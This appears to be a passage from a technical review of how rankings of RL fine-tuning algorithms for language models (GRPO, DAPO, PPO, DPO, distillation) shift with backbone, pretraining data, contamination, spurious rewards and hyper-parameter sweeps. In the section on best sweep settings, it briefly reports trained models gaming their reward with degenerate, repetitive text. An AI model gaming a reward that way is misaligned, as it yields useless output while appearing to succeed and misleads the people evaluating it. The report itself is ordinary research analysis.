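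The filter doesn't add information, though. To fill its batch with 512 mixed groups on the weak backbone, DAPO has to sample about 3,430 groups. GRPO could use those same groups for almost seven updates, with the 512 mixed groups spread across them. Plotting results by update therefore favors DAPO on a weak backbone, while plotting them by rollout tests only whether one large, less noisy update is better than seven small ones.

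Filtering alone also can't easily reverse a ranking, because its benefits and drawbacks both fall to about zero on the stronger backbone. For DAPO to fall behind GRPO there, one of its other changes, such as the penalty for overlong answers, would have to make its results worse.

Training sets mix easy and hard questions, so a backbone's average success rate isn't enough to predict how many groups are mixed. A model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has an average of 0.5 but no mixed groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* applies the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which Llama-3.1-8B's success rates over 64 attempts are public. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give a uniform group. With groups of 64, 17% would, mostly because the model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%.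 Another backbone would have a different distribution of success rates on the same problems.

The share of uniform groups also changes during training, because more groups become all correct as the model learns to answer more questions. This happens sooner with a backbone that starts out strong, so the length of training can also affect the comparison.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

If $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, and Dr. GRPO does not, is

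$$s=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} .$$

With one success in eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and $s$ is 0.331.

| Correct rollouts | Success, with division | Failure, with division | Success, without | Failure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

A group's total weight is the sum of the absolute values. A group with one success or one failure has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

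If every question had the same success rate, the division would mostly rescale the whole update, and common optimizers largely cancel that rescaling. The division matters when success rates vary across questions, and how much they vary depends on the backbone as much as on the questions.

Given the Big-Math success rates, if groups were very large, problems that the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would get 13.9% of the total weight without the division and 24.7% with it. With groups of eight, their share rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because most groups on such problems are all correct or all wrong and get no weight with or without the division. At common group sizes, this shift in weight probably contributes little to rank reversals.

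The division may matter more when training includes a KL penalty. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, for a group with one success, dropping the division shrinks the advantages nearly threefold at a group size of eight and about tenfold at sizes between 64 and 128. The penalty doesn't shrink with them, so at the same $\beta$ it constrains Dr. GRPO more than GRPO, and by a larger factor on a backbone that rarely succeeds.

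Extra weight on hard questions may or may not help, because a lone correct answer may be a breakthrough worth reinforcing or a lucky guess after faulty reasoning. Lucky guesses presumably make up a larger share of a weak backbone's correct answers, which would favor Dr. GRPO there, but the arithmetic alone can't establish this.

### Are the three algorithms settings of one quantity?

Bay and Yearick, who did the Big-Math calculation, make a stronger claim: GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO are three settings of one dial, the group's standard deviation. Their proof is short. Write $u_i$ for the gradient of rollout $i$'s log-probability, and $\bar u_+$ and $\bar u_-$ for its averages over the correct and the wrong rollouts. Under GRPO the correct rollouts all have the advantage $(G-k)/(Gs)$ and the wrong ones $-k/(Gs)$, so the update from one group is

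$$g=\frac1G\sum_i\hat A_i u_i=\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2 s}\,(\bar u_+-\bar u_-)=s\,(\bar u_+-\bar u_-).$$

Without the division, the factor $s$ becomes $s^2$. The identity is exact for rewards of 0 and 1 on the first update after sampling, when clipping has no effect.

The dial describes fairly well how GRPO and Dr. GRPO treat the standard deviation, but it works less well for DAPO. The formula given for DAPO is GRPO's formula with uniform groups set to zero, but $s$ is already zero for those groups, so the two formulas always give the same result. DAPO changes which prompts take the empty places in the batch, and the formula for a single group doesn't cover that.

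The claim that the standard deviation is the size of the update also needs a condition. It holds if the contrast $\bar u_+-\bar u_-$ is equally long for every group, as it is in their simplest case, a prompt with one adjustable parameter. Suppose instead that the rollouts' gradients all have length $S$ and point in unrelated directions, which is a rough picture of very different answers in a model with billions of weights. The update's length is then

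$$s\,S\sqrt{\frac1k+\frac1{G-k}}=\frac{S}{\sqrt G},$$

which is the same for one success in eight as for four. Gradients in a real model probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

Bay and Yearick also leave out much of what separates the algorithms in practice. Dr. GRPO removes length normalization as well, and DAPO makes three changes besides the filter. The three algorithms differ in one shared respect, but also in several others.

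The simulated training run uses 6,000 prompts with one parameter each, groups of eight samples, and starting difficulties from Big-Math. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, and Dr. GRPO had raised it to 0.88. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $s$, which is never above 0.5. This at least doubles the step, so some of GRPO's lead may come just from larger steps. The simulated DAPO also seems to resample the same prompt until it gets a group with both correct and incorrect answers, whereas the real algorithm moves on to other prompts. No language model was involved, so the link between the backbone and DAPO's advantage has been derived but not measured.

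### Random rewards that help some backbones

Backbones differ in the tendencies they learned during pretraining as well as in their success rates. RL can strengthen these tendencies even when the reward carries no information.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train ten models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with five rewards. One was given for correct answers, another for answers that matched the most common of 64 answers sampled from the model before training, a third for any answer in a box, and a fourth only for a wrong answer that the model often gave. The fifth was 1 or 0 at random.

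For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the score on MATH-500, the 500-problem version of MATH, was 49.4% before training. It rose by this much:

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Most common answer | 27.1 |
| Chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

A gap measured on 500 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, so these gains are too large to be explained by which problems happened to be chosen. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards. The two OLMo models improved clearly only with the correct reward, and spurious rewards left the Llama models' scores flat or lowered them.

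Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to the models' writing Python code in their answers without being able to run it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but got only 39.9% of those right, compared with 61.5% of the others. When that model improved, nearly all of the gain came from questions on which it stopped writing code.

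Shao and colleagues confirmed through prompting that the habit's value depends on the backbone. When they forced every answer to begin with a statement that the model would use Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points without any training, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.4 points and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6.

The 21.4-point gain from random rewards is worrying for anyone comparing algorithms, because it means an algorithm can gain a lot on Qwen2.5-Math just by making the model more consistent in what it already does. A new algorithm that does this faster than GRPO could beat it on Qwen2.5-Math but not on Llama or OLMo.

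### Does clipping cause the gains?

Clipping might produce that kind of difference between algorithms. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel on average. Clipping upsets this balance because it stops only upward pushes when the probability is above the upper bound, and only downward pushes when it is below the lower bound. In both cases, the remaining pushes move the probability back toward its old value.

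*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a clipping distance of 0.2. For a token with probability 0.5, the bounds are 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping can take effect at either one. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper bound is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can then take effect only at the lower bound, so tokens that were already likely become more likely.

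Shao and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by removing clipping in three ways, two of which made only one update per batch of rollouts. Random rewards increased both code writing and accuracy with clipping, but neither rose in the same way over 650 steps without it, though further runs with other seeds went up or down by chance. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they give clipping as the explanation.

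If this explanation is right, clipping helps GRPO with several updates per batch on Qwen2.5-Math, and RLOO without clipping doesn't get that help. On a model with less useful habits, the same effect might do nothing or do harm, which could reverse the ranking of the two algorithms. But the clipping test covered only one backbone, and random rewards are an extreme case. With correct rewards, the effect of clipping may be too small to matter.

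Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They derive limits on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that it is too weak to teach the model anything, although it makes outputs less varied. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, so the effect may not be special to Qwen2.5-Math. In their account, random rewards do less damage to a model that is already strong.

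An experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that strength is not the whole explanation. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of the main pretraining stage, after 3,896 billion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage. The second had only about 0.1% more pretraining. Both trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards and the same initial LoRA weights, yet the outcomes differed. Because the rollouts were identical, the difference must come from how each checkpoint responds to them.

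*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on noisy rewards, treats why backbones respond differently as an open question because the studies use different prompts, clipping settings and models. This dispute over the cause doesn't cast much doubt on the difference itself.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues favor a third explanation, contamination, meaning that the backbone saw the test questions during pretraining. They gave each model the first 60% of a test problem and checked whether it could complete the text word for word.

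| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only this part of the question. The sharp drop on tests newer than the models is strong evidence that the older tests were in the pretraining data.

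To see what RL does without memorized answers, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems of 5 and 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance, random rewards improved it little or not at all, and inverted rewards ruined it. They conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500.

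The completion test is convincing, but the training experiment proves less than the paper claims. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more ways than being new to the model, and it required replacing the usual right-or-wrong reward with one that gives partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps on MATH-500 might be useless for long arithmetic even if the model had never seen MATH-500.

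Shao and colleagues' AIME results are a closer comparison. On AIME 2024, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and training with correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the completion test.

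Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template considerably lowers the score of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Much of the apparent improvement from RL only brought the model back to the level it reaches without the template.

All of these runs used GRPO, so they can't show whether contamination changes the order of algorithms. Contamination would raise every algorithm's score on a contaminated test, which could leave the order unchanged. The order would change if one algorithm were better at drawing out memorized answers and another at improving the reasoning. DAPO's well-known lead over GRPO was measured on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B. Wu and colleagues didn't test that model for contamination, but smaller models in the same family could complete some of the same problems.

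### Eleven backbones with one kind of reward

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared eleven Qwen and Llama models. They rewarded each rollout for agreeing with the majority of its group, without using the correct answers. This kind of training often helps at first and then collapses, because the model learns to give the same answer every time, right or wrong.

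The backbone strongly affected when the collapse came. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by about step 40, and versions with further training in mathematics or instruction following lasted longer but also failed. Among the small Qwen2.5 models, the math-specialized version and one trained on worked reasoning stayed stable, while the base and instruct versions gave almost unanimous answers by step 180. Smaller models lasted longer than larger ones in both families.

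He and colleagues propose using the step at which a model collapses to predict how much it will gain from RL with correct rewards. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024. With their fastest settings, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so the relationship may mostly reflect a difference between these two groups. It is still useful evidence that a model's gain depends on something it had before RL began.

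The comparison across backbones used only the majority reward, so it ranks backbones and not algorithms.

### Models with known pretraining data

Qwen's developers haven't published their pretraining data, so comparisons between Qwen and Llama can't isolate the data's effect. Researchers can get around this by changing the data. According to the summary in *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025), Gandhi and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of Llama models in their work on cognitive behaviors, which brought the models' results after RL closer to Qwen's.

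Zhao and colleagues, a different group from the one behind d1, went further and pretrained their own models from scratch. The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Nearly all of them saw the same two collections of mathematical text and code, plus varying amounts of three sets of solved problems:

- TinyGSM: 12.3 million problems with solutions written as short Python functions.
- OpenMathInstruct1: 1.8 million problems, with code between special tags.
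- OpenMathInstruct2: 14 million problems, with solutions in ordinary language.

Each set has a recognizable format, so the researchers could tell which one an answer imitated. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K's training questions with PPO, GRPO or expert iteration. Expert iteration samples 64 answers per question and trains the original model on the correct ones with supervised learning, then repeats this with answers from the improved model.

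With PPO, a 150M model trained on all three sets moved almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during the first pass through the questions, which is also when its accuracy rose most. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 64 tries fell slightly by the end, which fits the idea that RL was concentrating on existing abilities.

Small changes in the pretraining mix could change which answer format became dominant after PPO. One model's pretraining data included TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1. Initially, 62% of its answers used OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% used TinyGSM's, but PPO shifted it to TinyGSM's format, which was more accurate. With eight copies, the initial shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was again more accurate, but PPO shifted the model to OpenMathInstruct1's format. That model ended with lower accuracy and got worse near the end of training.

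Model size also affected which output format the models came to favor. The 1B models usually shifted to ordinary language rather than TinyGSM's code, even when, at the start, ordinary language was the rarest format and TinyGSM's code was the most accurate.

The amount gained also depended on the data. After PPO on GSM8K, Zhao and colleagues tested the 1B models on MATH-500.

| Solved problems in pretraining | Before PPO | After PPO | Gain |
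|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% | 4.8 |
| TinyGSM, four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% | 4.0 |
| TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% | 10.2 |
| All three sets | 33.4% | 43.8% | 10.4 |
| OpenMathInstruct2 and a further set, MMQA | 34.6% | 44.4% | 9.8 |

The three models pretrained on OpenMathInstruct2 gained about twice as much as the other two. Each gain has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the difference between any two models could be noise, but the pattern across all five is fairly clear. Since the architecture and training code were the same, the pretraining data probably explains the pattern.

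### PPO and GRPO on the same pretraining mixes

*Echo Chamber* also provides evidence on how algorithms rank, because it ran PPO and GRPO from the same 150M-parameter models in the same codebase, OpenRLHF. It used the same settings for both: eight rollouts per question, a learning rate of 0.000001 and a clipping distance of 0.2.

| Solved problems in pretraining | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| All three sets | Moves to TinyGSM's format as accuracy rises | Nears ordinary language, then switches to TinyGSM; accuracy drops and recovers |
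| TinyGSM, four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Moves to TinyGSM's format | Moves to TinyGSM's format, with a temporary drop |
| TinyGSM, eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Moves to OpenMathInstruct1's format; accuracy declines late | Moves to the same format; accuracy collapses and doesn't recover |
| One to eight copies of TinyGSM | Gains grow with the number of copies | Almost the same, but slightly lower with more copies |

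PPO did at least as well as GRPO on every pretraining mix for which Zhao and colleagues describe a difference. The mix changed the size of PPO's lead, which ranged from almost nothing to PPO declining while GRPO collapsed.

Expert iteration consistently did worse than PPO. On the model with eight copies of TinyGSM, PPO reached 60% on GSM8K, while expert iteration was still below 45% after three rounds, a gap of about eight standard errors. Zhao and colleagues suspect that expert iteration fell behind because it restarts from the original model every round. They tried several learning rates for the first round, and most made a difference of only 1 or 2 points.

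This is modest evidence that pretraining data does not routinely change how algorithms rank. The evidence is limited because the pretraining mixes were all mathematical, the GRPO results come from very small models, and the curves appear to show single runs.

The shared settings also may not have suited PPO and GRPO equally. OpenRLHF applies PPO's KL penalty to the reward and GRPO's to the loss. When Zhao and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, the PPO model kept some answers in ordinary language, while the GRPO model still moved to TinyGSM's format. The same coefficient evidently restrained PPO more, so GRPO might have been stable if its settings had been chosen separately.

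The most useful addition would be GRPO runs on the 1B models. PPO favored a different answer format at 1B than at 150M, so the backbones differ in a way known to affect training. If PPO still led on every mix, its lead would be unlikely to depend on one particular behavior of the 150M models.

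## Rankings under sweeps of settings

When algorithms share one set of hyper-parameters, as in *Echo Chamber* and DARE, the lower-scoring algorithm may be worse or may just have needed different settings. A sweep repeats the training with many combinations of settings, and can distinguish these cases if it includes values that work well for each algorithm.

### Equal settings or equal tuning

Suppose algorithm A does best at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with an accuracy of 60%, and algorithm B at $10^{-5}$, with 58%. Both lose accuracy as the rate moves away from its best value. If $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the rate divided by $10^{-6}$, their accuracies in percent might be

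$$a(x)=60-12x^2,\qquad b(x)=58-12(x-1)^2 .$$

| Learning rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | 48 | 10 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 60 | 46 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 48 | 58 |

With equal settings, the researcher picks one learning rate for both algorithms, and the winner depends on that choice. A wins below a rate of about $3.8\times10^{-6}$, and B wins above it. With equal tuning, each algorithm runs at its own best rate, and A wins by 2 points.

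Tuning both algorithms equally can also give a misleading comparison. If the researcher tries only learning rates of $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ for each, B scores 46 and looks very weak. The warning sign is that B's best rate lies at the edge of the range tried.

Picking the best run also favors lucky scores. If 27 settings were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would score about 2 points above the average. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it would score about 6 above. A sweep therefore gives a larger boost to algorithms whose scores vary more by chance, unless researchers rerun the chosen setting with new seeds.

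### Seventeen algorithms on two tasks

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, report more than 3,500 training runs. They count 17 algorithms, although their table of win rates has 18. They tested each algorithm with three learning rates ($10^{-7}$, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$), three weights for the KL penalty (0.05, 0.1 and 0.3) and three values of a hyper-parameter specific to that algorithm, such as the group size for GRPO. They chose this last hyper-parameter after talking to the developers of the methods.

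The TL;DR task was to summarize Reddit posts, and the H/H task was to give helpful and harmless answers. A 2B reward model scored the outputs on both tasks. A second set of TL;DR runs instead used a rule that combines a length penalty and word overlap with a human summary. The backbone was always a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already received supervised training on the task.

A 7B judge model compared answers from each algorithm's best run with the starting model's answers on 200 prompts. The table shows the share of comparisons that the trained model won for 9 of the 18 algorithms. Best-of-N cloning samples several answers and trains the model to imitate the best one, and RSO uses rejection sampling to discard poor answers.

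| Algorithm | TL;DR | H/H |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 64% | 67% |
| RSO | 61% | 66% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Deep Q-networks | 35% | 42% |

DPO, GRPO and the two versions of REINFORCE did well on both tasks. Spangher and colleagues also list IPO and best-of-N cloning among the consistently top performers, which is hard to reconcile with these results. On H/H, IPO barely improved on the starting model and ranked 13th of 18.

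The rankings of all 18 algorithms on the two tasks agree fairly well. Of the 153 pairs, 114 keep their order, 28 reverse and 11 are tied on at least one task, so Kendall's tau is 0.56. Two unrelated rankings would almost never agree that closely. More than half of the reversed pairs involve IPO or GPO, which includes DPO and IPO as special cases. The agreement is closer than in any comparison between DARE's two backbones, but much of it comes from pairs that match a good algorithm with a very poor one, such as deep Q-networks, that nobody would pick today.

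The order among the leaders is mostly noise. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points for a win rate and about 5 points for the gap between two algorithms. Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. That is about enough prompts to distinguish a true win rate of 60% from 50%, but two algorithms would have to differ by about 14 points for their difference to be detected with the same probability. GRPO's 6-point lead on TL;DR is well short of that. IPO's 18-point drop between the tasks is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts.

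The judge adds further uncertainty because Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If it errs at random in 30% of comparisons, a true win rate $w$ shows up as

$$0.7w+0.3(1-w)=0.3+0.4w .$$

A true gap of 10 points between two algorithms would then look like 4. The formula also caps the measured win rate at 70%, even for a model that wins every time. GRPO's 75% exceeds that cap, and the three scores of 69% would imply nearly perfect records. More likely, the judge tends to favor something these trained models have in common, so its errors aren't random.

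### The best settings in that sweep

Spangher and colleagues list the best settings by task and reward, which gives 48 best learning rates for 16 of the algorithms. Of these, 33 are $10^{-7}$, the lowest value in the sweep, and none is $10^{-5}$. Spangher and colleagues conclude that cautious updates help. Having so many best rates at the bottom of the sweep is also the warning sign from the toy example, because many of the algorithms might have done better still at a lower rate, and nobody knows which would have gained most. Another nine best rates are $5\times10^{-7}$, which isn't one of the three values they say they tried.

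The best learning rate differs between algorithms. Actor-critic, an older relative of PPO, did best at $10^{-6}$ in all three cases, whereas DPO, GRPO and both versions of REINFORCE always did best at $10^{-7}$. Comparing them at one shared rate would have put either actor-critic or the other algorithms at a disadvantage.

The best settings for a single algorithm also differ by task and reward. DPO's best KL weight was 0.05 with the rule-based reward and 0.3 with the reward model. PPO did best with a sampling temperature of 2 on TL;DR and 1 on H/H. Spangher and colleagues write that the best KL weights tend to be low, but 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 appear almost equally often in their list (17, 16 and 15 times).

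The best runs were chosen by reward and by word overlap with reference texts before win rates were measured. Some trained models had learned to get high rewards with degenerate text, including one that repeated a fragment of a word dozens of times. A different rule for choosing runs might have produced somewhat different winners.

The sweep shows how the ranking changes with the task, but only within one small model family. Spangher and colleagues leave other backbones, such as Llama, to future work.

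### The dispute over PPO and DPO

PPO's middling result bears on an earlier debate about whether DPO is as good as PPO. DPO had become popular as a replacement that takes less compute, and two papers examined the question in 2024.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) includes a small counterexample. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. In the training pair, the first is preferred to the second, and the reference model never gives the third. DPO's loss depends only on the first two answers, so it reaches its minimum once the second has a probability of zero, regardless of how the model splits the rest between the first and third. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes DPO's loss. PPO would not produce this model, because its penalty for drifting from the reference model rules out the third answer.

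*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two algorithms across many datasets and varied the reward model and the training prompts. According to Spangher and colleagues' summary, PPO slightly outperformed DPO on several benchmarks. Ahmadian and colleagues had found that simple REINFORCE variants could outperform PPO.

In the Gemma sweep, DPO beat PPO by about 10 points on both tasks, but this doesn't settle the 2024 dispute, which was about DPO trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. Spangher and colleagues used a version that collects new preferences during training, which removes one of the main differences between the two methods. They also tuned little that is specific to PPO. Its third hyper-parameter was the sampling temperature, and the sweep did not include the clipping distance or the settings of the value model.

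### Early speed and final level

Rankings can also change with the length of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how accuracy grows with training compute. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems and tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind. To each run they fitted the curve

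$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is the compute spent so far, $R_0$ the accuracy at the start, $A$ the final level that the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and $B$ the steepness of the rise.

Two hypothetical algorithms, P and Q, both start at 30% and have a steepness of 1.5. P approaches 55% and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours. Q approaches 61% but needs 2,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

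| GPU-hours | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| 4,000 | 52.2% | 52.9% |
| 16,000 | 54.6% | 59.7% |

A study that stopped at 2,000 GPU-hours would recommend P, and one that ran to 16,000 would recommend Q. Most academic comparisons stop early.

Khatri and colleagues saw such crossings between settings in real runs. Training with rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens started more slowly than training with 14,000 but later overtook it. Small batches also looked better at first but then fell behind large ones.

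"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" first compared the loss functions of DAPO, GSPO and CISPO on a common baseline. GSPO and CISPO reached much higher final performance than DAPO, with CISPO slightly ahead late in training. The paper then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which uses CISPO, and reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Switching ScaleRL back to DAPO's loss left final performance about the same but slowed learning, with a curve steepness of 1.77 compared with 2.01 for CISPO.

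The gap in final performance between CISPO and DAPO depended on the rest of the recipe. Numerical precision is a likely reason, since Khatri and colleagues found that raising it greatly helps losses like DAPO's. They still prefer CISPO because it is less sensitive to its clipping bound. An untuned comparison will therefore tend to favor CISPO.

Performance was similar whether the advantage was divided by the group's standard deviation (GRPO), by the whole batch's standard deviation, or not at all (Dr. GRPO). This fits the calculation from the Big-Math success rates, in which dividing by the standard deviation shifted little weight at common group sizes.

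Three repeated ScaleRL runs gave an error margin of 0.02 for the final level, so a difference of a point or two between fitted levels means nothing. The fit itself is another source of error. Early in a run, when $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the curve is approximately

$$R(C)\approx R_0+(A-R_0)\Big(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\Big)^B .$$

This expression stays the same if $A-R_0$ doubles and $C_{\text{mid}}$ grows by a factor of $2^{1/B}$, so data from before the bend can't distinguish a high final level reached late from a lower one reached early.

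*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) raises the related objection that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets. A straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no plateau, fitted its runs about as well as the S-shaped curve. Extrapolation worked up to about twice the compute on math, but less well on code and planning. Khatri and colleagues' own checks also mostly covered a doubling, from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours and from 50,000 to 100,000. Their curves are good evidence about which recipe will lead at twice the budget, but much weaker evidence about which will lead at ten times the budget.

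### PPO, GRPO and DAPO on a small model

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown and tested it on four general benchmarks. These included BBH, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

| Benchmark | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without its filter |
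|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BBH | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

DAPO comes first or ties for first everywhere. PPO and GRPO swap places on MATH, but the gap is only 0.4 points, less than one standard error even with 5,000 problems. The only lead over GRPO that clearly exceeds sampling error is DAPO's 1.8 points on MMLU-Pro, about three standard errors.

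The winning version lacks one of DAPO's main parts, the filter that replaces uniform groups. In Lian's runs, the filter made each step more than 25% slower. Accuracy stopped improving at around step 75 with the filter but kept rising without it. The filter discards whole groups and never picks answers out of a mixed one, so it doesn't work as Lian suggests, by removing correct answers and leaving the model to learn from the better of the bad ones. The result may still be right for this model and task.

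Lian tuned the entropy bonus (a reward for varied output) and learning rate for PPO, the group size and KL penalty for GRPO, and the group size and filter for DAPO. GRPO did best with a KL coefficient between 0.0075 and 0.01 and much worse at 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*. Using that value for this small model would have put GRPO further behind.

Lian also tested an existing model, MobileLLM-R1-950M, with different limits on answer length. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 52.2% with a limit of 2,500 tokens to 73.4% with a limit of 16,000, a difference many times the largest gap between the three algorithms.

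### GRPO against on-policy distillation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, found an order that survived most changes of settings. They compared GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which a model, called the student, writes rollouts and a stronger, frozen teacher model grades every token. For each position in a rollout, the student minimizes

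$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$. The sum runs over the student's 16 most likely tokens. There is no reward for a correct answer. Their version of GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does.

Distillation gives feedback on every token, so it might learn faster, especially on problems that the student never solves, but it takes more compute per token. Liu and colleagues estimate that GRPO needs $10N_s$ operations per generated token for a student with $N_s$ parameters, and that a teacher with $N_t$ parameters adds $2N_t$. With a 1.7B student and a 32B teacher, distillation takes 4.8 times as much compute per token as GRPO.

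The experiments varied nine factors one at a time. All of them used Qwen students and an external teacher, which is a finished model from outside the experiment. "Competition score" in the table is the average over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, which have 143 problems in total.

| Factor | Variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of training problems | Eight subsets, by how often student and teacher solve them | GRPO ahead in all eight on similar problems, in five on competition score |
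| Learning rate | Five values | Best competition score 18.9 for GRPO, 18.4 for distillation |
| Batch size | 64, 128 or 256 prompts | GRPO 24.0, 20.9, 19.5; distillation from a 4B teacher 17.3, 16.2, 16.0 |
| Distillation loss | 16 tokens per position or only the sampled one | Almost no difference |
| Long reasoning before the answer | Off or on | GRPO loses 2.1 points, distillation 2.1 to 8.2 |
| Student's starting point | Base model or after supervised training | GRPO ahead, once by only 0.3 points |
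| Student size | 1.7B, 4B or 8B | GRPO ahead |
| Training domain | Two math sets, two code sets | GRPO ahead on tests from the same domain |
| Training stack | Two versions of verl, and the library tinker | GRPO ahead in all three |

GRPO also won in the subset that should have suited distillation best, which has problems that the student failed in all 32 attempts and the teacher solved more than 60% of the time. Distillation had the higher competition score in three subsets, all made up of problems that the teacher rarely or never solved. Students trained on code also did better on math after distillation than after GRPO, by roughly 10 points with the 32B teacher. What students learn from distillation evidently doesn't depend much on the training problems.

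The learning-rate sweep is a real case of the toy example. GRPO's competition score ranged from 8.6 to 18.9 across the rates, and training collapsed at the highest one. Distillation from the 4B teacher stayed between 14.1 and 18.4. A researcher who had used only the highest rate would have concluded that distillation was clearly better. With tuning, GRPO leads by half a point, which is far too small a difference to rank the two methods on 143 problems. GRPO does, however, reach its score with a little over half the compute.

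Liu and colleagues give two different values for each algorithm's best learning rate. In one version, GRPO does best at $2\times10^{-6}$ and distillation at $5\times10^{-6}$. If that version is correct, most of the other comparisons would slightly favor GRPO, because they use $2\times10^{-6}$ for both. GRPO might do better still at a lower rate, since $2\times10^{-6}$ is the lowest in the sweep.

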